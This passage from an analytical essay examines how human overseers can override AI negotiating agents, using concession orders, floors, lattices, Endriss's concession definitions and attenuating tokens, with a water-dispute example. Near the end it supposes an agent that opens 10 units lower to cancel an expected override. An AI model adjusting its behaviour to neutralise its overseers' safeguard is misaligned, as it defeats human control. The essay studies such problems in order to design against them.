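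The weakness of hiding the floor is that B may guess wrong. If B thinks there is an 80% chance that the floor is 25, demanding 75 brings it 65 on average, so it takes the risk. If the floor is in fact 45, the talks fail and the two sides share 50 units instead of 100. Powell notes that under this kind of uncertainty the best offer generally carries some risk of war. Clifton lists private information, together with the incentive to misrepresent it, among the three standard explanations of why rational parties fight. Overseers who hide their floor deliberately create one of the conditions for the conflict they want to avoid.

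Such secrets are also hard to keep. Zhu and colleagues instructed their buyers not to reveal their budgets unless necessary, but many readily did so when the seller asked. Sellers then anchored their offers to the budget, even when it was above the list price, and some buyers paid it. Overseers can avoid this by not telling the agent the floor and having a separate program do the check.

Even then, B can learn the floor by testing it. If it knows only that the floor lies between 25 and 75, it can demand the middle of the remaining range each time and see whether the overseers give in. Six negotiations would narrow the range to less than one unit. An agent that deals with thousands of firms would quickly reveal its floor if the firms shared their results. Clifton also expects that AI systems may become able to verify parts of each other's internal workings, which could make limits harder to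 hide.

A floor could instead change with the circumstances, for example by always equalling what A would get by refusing. When a drought cuts the yield of A's wells to 15 units, the floor falls to 15, and the overseers can still accept a deal worth 20. When B threatens to wreck the wells, the floor falls to 5, and they can surrender. But B can then lower the floor by making threats, and a harsher threat would bring B a better deal, so this kind of floor rewards the behaviour it should protect A from. If the overseers lowered the floor for droughts but not for threats, it would again forbid the surrender.

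The floor could also vary at random. After B makes its demand, a computer could draw a number between 25 and 50, with every value equally likely, and the overseers could accept only if A would keep at least that much. The table assumes that the agent also refuses anything below the floor and that both sides get 25 units if the talks fail.

| B's demand | What A would keep | Chance that A accepts | B's average result |
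|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 25 | 0% | 25 |
| 65 | 35 | 40% | 41 |
| 60 | 40 | 60% | 46 |
| 50 | 50 | 100% | 50 |

B does best by asking for only 50, which A always accepts. With these figures, the random floor gives A a fair share with no risk of failure, which neither a known nor a hidden floor can guarantee. Nobody seems to have tried it with AI agents, however, and it depends on two assumptions.

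One is that the computer knows roughly what B could get elsewhere. If B has the offer of 65 from the town downstream, its best demand is 70. A would accept that only 20% of the time, so four out of five negotiations would fail even though both sides could have gained.

The other is that the overseers will refuse. If B demands 60 and the computer draws 45, the overseers have to turn down 40 units and take 25. They will be tempted to ignore the draw, and if B expects them to, it will go back to demanding 75. To make the floor credible, the overseers would have to give up their freedom to concede, as Schelling's house buyer did with his bet, but the override exists to preserve that freedom.

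## Is a partial order enough to run the override?

The main rule is that an override may only make the agent's position more conciliatory, and a floor limits how far it may go. The reply-by-reply test can't always determine which of two moves is more conciliatory, so the rule has to work with an order that leaves some pairs of moves unranked.

### The rule

Let x and y be two positions that A could take, and write x ≼ y if B gets at least as much under x as under y whichever reply it gives. This means that x ranks at or below y in escalation. The rule is:

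The overseers may replace y with x only if x ≼ y.

Suppose A's position is (40, 5), meaning B gets 40 units by accepting and 5 by refusing. The overseers may order A to move to (50, 5), (40, 25) or any other pair in which neither number is lower.

The override needs the order to have only two properties. It must be *reflexive*, meaning that x ≼ x, so that the overseers can confirm a position without breaking the rule. It must also be *transitive*, meaning that if x ≼ y and y ≼ z, then x ≼ z. Suppose the overseers give ten orders in a row, each of which satisfies the rule, and the agent makes no moves in between. Applying transitivity nine times shows that the last position ranks at or below the starting position. The same reasoning applies to any number of orders, so the overseers cannot leave A's position more hostile than they found it.

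This argument doesn't require comparing unranked positions. If x and y are unranked relative to each other, x ≼ y is false, so the overseers can't give the order. Gaps in the ranking rule out some of their options, but they can't turn a series of permitted orders into an escalation.

Computer scientists have used partial orders in this way since the 1970s. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, gave every file a security label and let information pass from one file to another only if the order of the labels permitted it. The labels "medical" and "financial" are unranked relative to each other, so nothing may pass in either direction between a medical file and a financial one. Denning required transitivity because a program that may copy file 1 into file 2, and file 2 into file 3, can get the contents of file 1 into file 3 even if copying them directly is banned.

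Denning also required that no two different labels rank at or below each other, but only to avoid redundant labels. The override doesn't need this requirement. If A could deliver B's 40 units through either of two pipes, the overseers may switch pipes as often as they like, because B gets the same either way.

The wording of the rule matters more in a partial order than in a total order, where "x ranks at or below y" and "x does not rank above y" mean the same thing. In a partial order they can differ, because some positions rank neither above nor below the current one. A rule that only forbade overseers to escalate would allow every move to one of these unranked positions.

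### What to do with unranked moves

Designers can allow unranked moves, forbid them or refer them to someone else. Allowing them defeats the purpose of the override. Suppose A has already dropped its canal threat, and its overseers give two orders:

| | B accepts | B refuses | Compared with the previous position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 25 | |
| After the first order | 25 | 30 | unranked |
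| After the second order | 35 | 20 | unranked |

With the first order, A cuts its offer and promises B 5 extra units if the talks fail. With the second, A improves the offer, takes back the promise and threatens to reduce B's supply by 5 units if B refuses. Each order raises one of B's payoffs and lowers the other, so neither is an escalation. Together they leave B 5 units worse off whether it accepts or refuses.

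The same trick works for almost any escalation. The overseers only have to pass through a position where accepting is worse for B than it will be at the end and refusing is better than it was at the start. The most natural way is to walk out and come back. From (40, 5), the overseers leave peacefully, which gives (25, 25). They then return with the old threat and an offer of 35, which gives (35, 5). This cuts the offer by 5 units, yet the test classifies neither order as hostile.

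*Money-Pump Arguments*, a philosophical study of rational choice, describes a similar trap. Someone who cannot rank an apple against an orange may also be unable to rank the orange against a slightly worse apple. If they swap the apple for the orange and then the orange for the worse apple, they end up with less than they started with, though neither swap looked like a mistake. According to the study, this is an unreliable way to exploit people, because they may decline the second swap. That offers little protection here, since overseers who want to escalate will choose both steps themselves.

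One remedy is to look back before choosing. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* considers people who find several plans acceptable but rule out any that is worse than one they could have chosen earlier. It proves, under fairly general assumptions, that they then never end up with something worse than they began with, even though some of their options stay unranked.

Overseers could do something similar by recording every position they replace and refusing any new position that ranks above one of them. This would block the second order in the table, because (35, 20) is worse for B than (40, 25). But it would not protect A's offers. From (40, 5), the overseers could still order (6, 6), which takes away most of the offer and gives B one extra unit if B refuses.

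Forbidding unranked moves closes this loophole too. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) describes a similar rule from the economist Bewley, under which people who cannot rank all their options keep a default unless they rank an alternative above it. For the override, the default is the position the agent holds when the overseers step in.

The drawback is that overseers lose the hostile orders and also many harmless ones, such as some peaceful exits and the pump seller's lower price with later delivery.

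This problem grows with the number of replies B can give. Suppose an order raises or lowers each of B's payoffs at random. With two replies, the test leaves half of all orders unranked. With four, as when B can also divert the stream, it leaves seven in eight unranked, and with ten, about 998 in 1,000. Overseers don't give orders at random, and many orders change only one payoff. Still, a rule that divides B's choices more finely will block more orders.

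The overseers can replace any blocked order with a permitted one by giving B the better of the two payoffs for each reply. Instead of exiting peacefully, they can drop the threat and keep the offer. The disadvantage for A is that it can get rid of a threat only by keeping every offer. This does little harm if the offer was sensible, but if the agent has offered 90 units by mistake, the overseers have to honour it.

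#### Referring them to someone else

A working system in cloud computing combines forbidding with referral. AWS's *Checks for validating policies* describes software that checks, when customers of Amazon's cloud service edit the rules on who may use their data, whether the new version grants any access that a reference version did not. A version that removes a hundred permissions and adds one therefore fails. In the rare cases where the software cannot tell, it also fails the new version and leaves the customer to inspect the relevant statement by hand.

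A panel that reviewed bargaining moves would have a harder task. The customer's question has an answer that the software could not find, whereas an unranked move really is better for B under one reply and worse under another. Every unranked move can also be split into a concession and an escalation. To get from (40, 5) to (25, 25), the overseers can order (40, 25) at once and then ask the panel to approve the step down to (25, 25), which withdraws the offer. The panel would therefore in effect be approving escalations, so it should be independent of A. Splitting the move also removes the threat immediately, however long the panel takes.

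B could also be the referee, since it knows its own payoffs, but asking it leads to payoffs the overseers could have ordered without asking. If A asks B whether to leave peacefully, a B that meant to accept will say no and get 40, while a B that meant to refuse will say yes and get 25, so B's payoffs are (40, 25).

Giving every position a score would fill the gaps, but any such score has to rank some pairs that the test leaves unranked. *Why Not Subagents?* explains why a score can't just treat unranked options as equal. In the two-order example, (25, 30) is unranked against both (40, 25) and (35, 20). If unranked positions shared a score, all three would have the same one, yet (40, 25) is more conciliatory than (35, 20).

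The average of B's two payoffs is one such score. It is safe against the two-order trick because every escalation lowers it. Using it is equivalent to judging by B's expected payoff with the chance that B accepts fixed at 50%, so overseers would approve a peaceful exit from (40, 5) even if B was almost certain to accept. Fixing the chance before any quarrel begins would at least stop overseers from adjusting it to suit themselves.

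### Two orders at once

Several people may hold the override and use it at the same time. Suppose one of A's overseers raises the offer, ordering (50, 5), while another cancels the threat, ordering (40, 25). These positions are unranked, so if the software processes the orders one at a time, it will accept whichever arrives first and block the other. It should instead merge them into a position at least as conciliatory as both, and no more conciliatory than necessary. Taking the higher number for each reply gives (50, 25).

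Denning needed the same operation for files that combine information from several sources. A report that draws on medical and financial records carries both labels, so it can go only to files that also carry both. She required every pair of labels to have a single lowest label at or above both, which makes the order a *lattice*.

A merger of this kind is always possible when positions can use any numbers, but it may not be when they must come from a fixed list. Suppose A's lawyers have approved only (40, 5), (50, 5), (40, 25) and (60, 25). The merged position then has to be (60, 25), which gives away 10 units more than either overseer wanted. If the lawyers have also approved (50, 30), in which A gives B 5 units even without a deal, there are two candidates, and neither ranks below the other.

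A merged order also needs its own check against the floor. Suppose A's offer of 40 leaves it 60 units. One overseer raises the offer by 15, and another promises 10 units for the upkeep of B's wells if B signs. A would keep 45 units under the first order alone, 50 under the second alone and 35 under both. With a floor of 40, the merged order fails even though each order passes on its own.

### A guaranteed way down

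In a crisis, overseers need to know that they can always call for something milder. Denning assumed that her partial order had a lowest label, for information that may go anywhere. The least escalatory bargaining position is total surrender. In the water dispute this is (100, 50), where A gives B all 100 units if B accepts and, if B refuses, hands over its own 25 on top of B's 25. With a floor of 25 units for A, the lowest position is (75, 25).

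The overseers rarely need to go that far, because a position without threats is usually enough. They can always reach one by dropping every threat and keeping every offer, since this cannot lower any of B's payoffs. So a fixed menu must include, for each position with threats, the same position without them. Rules that protect third parties weaken this guarantee, because they may forbid the overseers from dropping the threat over the stream.

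### Chains of concessions among several parties

When more than two parties negotiate, the definition of a concession affects what a series of concessions can lead to. Endriss examined his seven definitions for several properties. The third column below covers *composition*, meaning that two concessions in a row always add up to a concession. The fourth covers *deadlock*, in which the parties have not agreed but none of them has a move that counts as a concession.

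| Definition | Talks must end | Concessions compose | No deadlock | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (all others gain) | yes | yes | no | at least one of the others can spot a breach |
| Weak (one other gains) | no | no | yes | the others, if they talk to each other |
| Pareto (one gains, none loses) | yes | yes | left open | the others, if they talk to each other |
| Utilitarian (others' total rises) | yes | yes | yes | none of the others alone |
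| Egalitarian (others' lowest payoff rises) | yes | yes | no | none of the others alone |
| Nash (product of others' payoffs rises) | yes | yes | only if every deal gives everyone more than 0 | none of the others alone |
| Egocentric (mover loses) | yes | yes | yes | only the mover |

The weak definition fails on the first two properties because a party can alternate forever between two proposals, one better for its first opponent and the other better for its second. Each switch counts as a concession, yet the party returns to its original proposal every second switch. Allowing unranked moves is the same mistake, because a move then counts as a concession if it raises one opponent's payoff, even if it lowers the others'.

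Under the strong definition, talks can stall. Suppose three parties propose x1, x2 and x3 respectively, there are no other deals, and these are their payoffs:

| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Party 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Party 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

They have not agreed, because party 3 gets less from x1 than from its own proposal and party 1 gets less from the other two proposals than from x1. No party can make a strong concession, which has to make both of the other parties better off. Party 2 gets 2 from every deal, so parties 1 and 3 cannot make it better off, and party 2 could make only party 1 better off.

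In the preprint of Endriss's paper, party 2 gets 3 from x1, which spoils the example because party 3 can switch to x1 and make both of the others better off. If that 3 is replaced with 2, the same switch is a Pareto concession but not a strong one. This fits *Errata*, where Endriss withdrew the example as a proof that Pareto concessions can deadlock, kept the claim about strong concessions, and called the Pareto case an open problem.

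A different set of payoffs settles the Pareto case under the rules of the protocol, with the parties again proposing x1, x2 and x3:

| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Party 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Party 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

There is no agreement, because each proposal gives one party less than that party's own proposal would. If party 1 switches to either of the other deals, party 2 is worse off. Any switch by party 2 makes party 3 worse off, and any switch by party 3 makes party 1 worse off, so a negotiation that allows only Pareto concessions can deadlock.

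One might object that each party here proposes its second choice. With four parties, a deadlock can occur even if everyone proposes its favourite. Suppose the parties rank the deals from best to worst as follows:

- Party 1: x1, x2, x3, x4
- Party 2: x2, x1, x4, x3
- Party 3: x3, x4, x1, x2
- Party 4: x4, x3, x2, x1

Whichever party moves, and whichever deal it moves to, somebody else loses.

Endriss considers deadlock worse than endless talks, because designers can end the talks by tightening the definition of a concession but can fix a deadlock only by loosening it. He describes a protocol by Wooldridge and colleagues that loosens it through *backtracking*, which lets a party propose something that is neither a concession nor a repetition. If the override allowed backtracking, overseers could again escalate in two steps.

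Deadlock can also come from the parties' strategies. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) studies agents that count each other's concessions and make a new proposal only when the others have kept pace. In its example, the first and third agents repeat old proposals while the second keeps accepting the first one's offer, which the third keeps rejecting. They are deadlocked because accepting an offer does not count as a concession, and the remedy is to count it as one. An override needs the same rule, since ordering an agent to accept the other side's terms changes its position as much as a new offer does.

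The last column of the table on the seven definitions matters most for an override. Endriss points out that an outside observer usually can't tell whether a new proposal is a true concession, because the parties may keep their payoffs private or lie about them. But when there are only two parties, each can check the other's moves using only its own payoffs. B can therefore notice when A's overseers break the rule, even if the overseers can't be sure. If A logs every order and shows B the log, B can complain about breaches, but somebody would have to judge the complaints because B could make false ones.

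### Permissions that can only shrink

Some computer access tokens follow a one-way rule that software can check. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced tokens whose holders can pass on weaker versions by adding conditions. Someone with full access to a storage service can make a token for a few blocks of data, then another that allows only reading from those blocks. Adding a condition replaces the token's signature with a new one computed from the old signature and the condition. Anyone who receives the new token can add more conditions, but can't remove one without the signature from before it was added.

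Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, a draft proposal for an internet standard with no official standing yet, applies the idea to AI agents that hand tasks to other agents. A token lists the tools an agent may use and the inputs it may give them. A token made from it can permit no more than the original and must expire no later. The software checks the expiry date separately.

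The draft requires software to reject any pair of restriction types that the rules don't expressly cover. For example, if a token allows three named files, its holder may pass on permission for two of them, but not for "every file except one".

Overseers could compare promises in a similar way, by their conditions instead of their value to B. *Enacting Protocols by Commitment Concession* (Yolum and Singh, 2007) does this for a customer and a merchant who don't trust each other. The customer can promise to pay once the goods arrive, to pay if the merchant promises to send them, or simply to pay. Each promise requires less of the merchant than the one before. If each side insists on acting last, the trade never happens, so Yolum and Singh let both sides relax their conditions in turn and take on risk gradually.

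In the water dispute, suppose A promises 40 units if B signs and pays for a pipe. Dropping the payment is a concession as long as B wants the water at all. With a threat, adding a condition is a concession, as when A changes "we close the canal if you refuse" to "we close the canal if you both refuse and divert the stream". Software could check such changes from the wording alone if the agent wrote its commitments in a fixed format.

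The comparison with tokens fails in two ways. First, an empty token, which permits nothing, is harmless, and Niyikiza counts it as valid, but the most conciliatory bargaining position is ruinous. Second, a file server behaves the same towards a weaker token, but a rival may behave differently towards a milder opponent.

### When a concession makes conflict more likely

The reply-by-reply test does not predict B's reply, and a concession can change that reply. Suppose A offers 40 units and threatens to close the canal, and B is considering holding out for 65. B thinks there is an even chance that A would give way, so holding out would bring it 35 units on average (half of 65 if A gives way, plus half of 5 if it doesn't). B accepts the 40.

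A's overseers now raise the offer to 50. B takes this as a sign of weakness and puts the chance that A gives way at 80%. That makes holding out worth 53 units to B (0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 5), so B turns down the 50. The order was a concession by every definition, and B expects to gain from it. But if B's new estimate is right, the canal has a one in five chance of closing, where before it had none, and A's district can expect 31 units instead of 60.

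Leaving the override unused can also affect B. Denning noticed that if a program changes a file only when a secret number is zero, it can reveal something about the number even when it leaves the file alone. Similarly, if B knows that A's overseers are watching and could cancel a threat, it may take their silence as approval, which makes the threat more believable than it would have been without an override.

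The overseers could try to rank outcomes instead of moves, but they would have to forecast B's behaviour and could easily choose forecasts that suited them. *Safe Pareto improvements* don't require a forecast. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* defines them as changes to the way agents bargain that leave every side better off whatever strategies they started with. In one version, the sides bargain as before, but if the talks fail they honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

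In the water dispute, A could keep the canal open after a refusal in exchange for 15 of B's 25 units. A would then have 40 units and B 10, whereas closing the canal would leave them with 15 and 5. From B's side, the position changes from (40, 5) to (40, 10), which is a concession under the test. B also has less reason to hold out than if A had dropped the threat entirely. But B would have to commit to handing over the water, and A's overseers can't order that.

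A's own agent may adjust too. If it expects the overseers to raise every offer by 10 units, it can open 10 units lower, which cancels the override. DiGiovanni raises the same worry about safe Pareto improvements, where agents that expect a safeguard to soften conflict may demand more from the start. One condition under discussion is that an agent should demand what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the other side would not use the safeguard. Designers could test an override similarly by running the agent with and without the override and comparing its opening positions.

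### Concessions that overseers cannot take back

The rule compares each order with the position just before it, so every concession becomes the baseline for the next order. Suppose the overseers move from (40, 5) to (50, 25) after a report that B is about to attack A's wells, and an hour later they learn that the report was false. They can't order a return to (40, 5), because that would be an escalation. Transitivity stops a series of orders from adding up to an escalation, but it also stops the overseers from undoing a mistaken concession.

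Designers could instead compare every order with the position the overseers found when they first stepped in. The overseers could then go back to (40, 5) but no further. The AWS software permits something similar, since customers choose the reference version. But B may already have acted on the better offer, and overseers could raise and cut the offer repeatedly to put pressure on B.

It is safer to give a concession an end date when ordering it. If the overseers offer 50 units until Friday and 40 after that, the order is a concession. The return to 40 is not a new move, just as it is not a new move when any other offer ends on its announced date.

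The agent also needs a limit on returning to its old position, since otherwise it could undo an overseer's order a minute later. A permanent limit would go too far, particularly when values change over time. Endriss mentions an objection by Winoto and colleagues to protocols that allow only concessions. A seller values perishable goods less as time passes, so a buyer may do better to lower its offer as the talks go on. A buying agent that could never go back on an overseer's order would have to keep offering the price of fresh goods.

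An order with an end date binds the agent only until that date. The overseers can suspend the canal threat until Friday in this way and extend the suspension if the danger has not passed by then, because each extension is a concession.
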